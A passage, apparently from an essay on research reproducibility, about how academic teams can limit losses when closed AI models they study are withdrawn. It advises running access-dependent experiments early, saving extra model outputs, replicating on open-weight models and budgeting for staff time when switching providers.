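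The plan could still fail if the developer found enough computers elsewhere, or if a government forbade the access, as happened with Mythos. But the researchers would keep the machines and could use them to train open-weight models, so the money would not be wasted. Universities could not afford the plan, and it makes sense only for a coalition with very rich donors.

### What researchers can do for themselves

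Most groups will have no special contract and no data center. They can still reduce how much they lose.

Research teams should run the experiments that depend on access before they review the literature or write the paper. Peer review would still be a risk. If a team started on GPT-5 the day it came out, worked for six months and then spent a year in review, the model would have been gone for two months when the paper appeared. The team might be unable to run one more comparison if a reviewer asked for it. Before submitting, the team should run the controls a skeptical reader would want, even if that delays the paper.

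Saved files and answers let other people check the analysis, but not ask the model anything new. A team can partly make up for this by asking the model several thousand extra questions before access ends, including many unrelated to the study, since nobody knows which will matter later. It should also check that its contract allows it to keep and share the answers, because Twitter threatened researchers over data they had already collected.

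If researchers repeat their main result on an open-weight model, others have a version of the experiment that no company can withdraw. The repeat cannot confirm the size of the effect in the closed model.

A budget for changing source should cover staff time as well as fees. Suppose a team has to retrain 20 models at $60 each, the earlier estimate for GPT-4o, and a researcher paid $2,000 a week needs six weeks to move the code and repeat the tests. The training costs $1,200 and the labor $12,000, so a budget for fees alone would cover less than a tenth of the total. Money won't help if no provider still offers the model, so the team should open an account with a second provider, and run the model there, while that provider still accepts new users.
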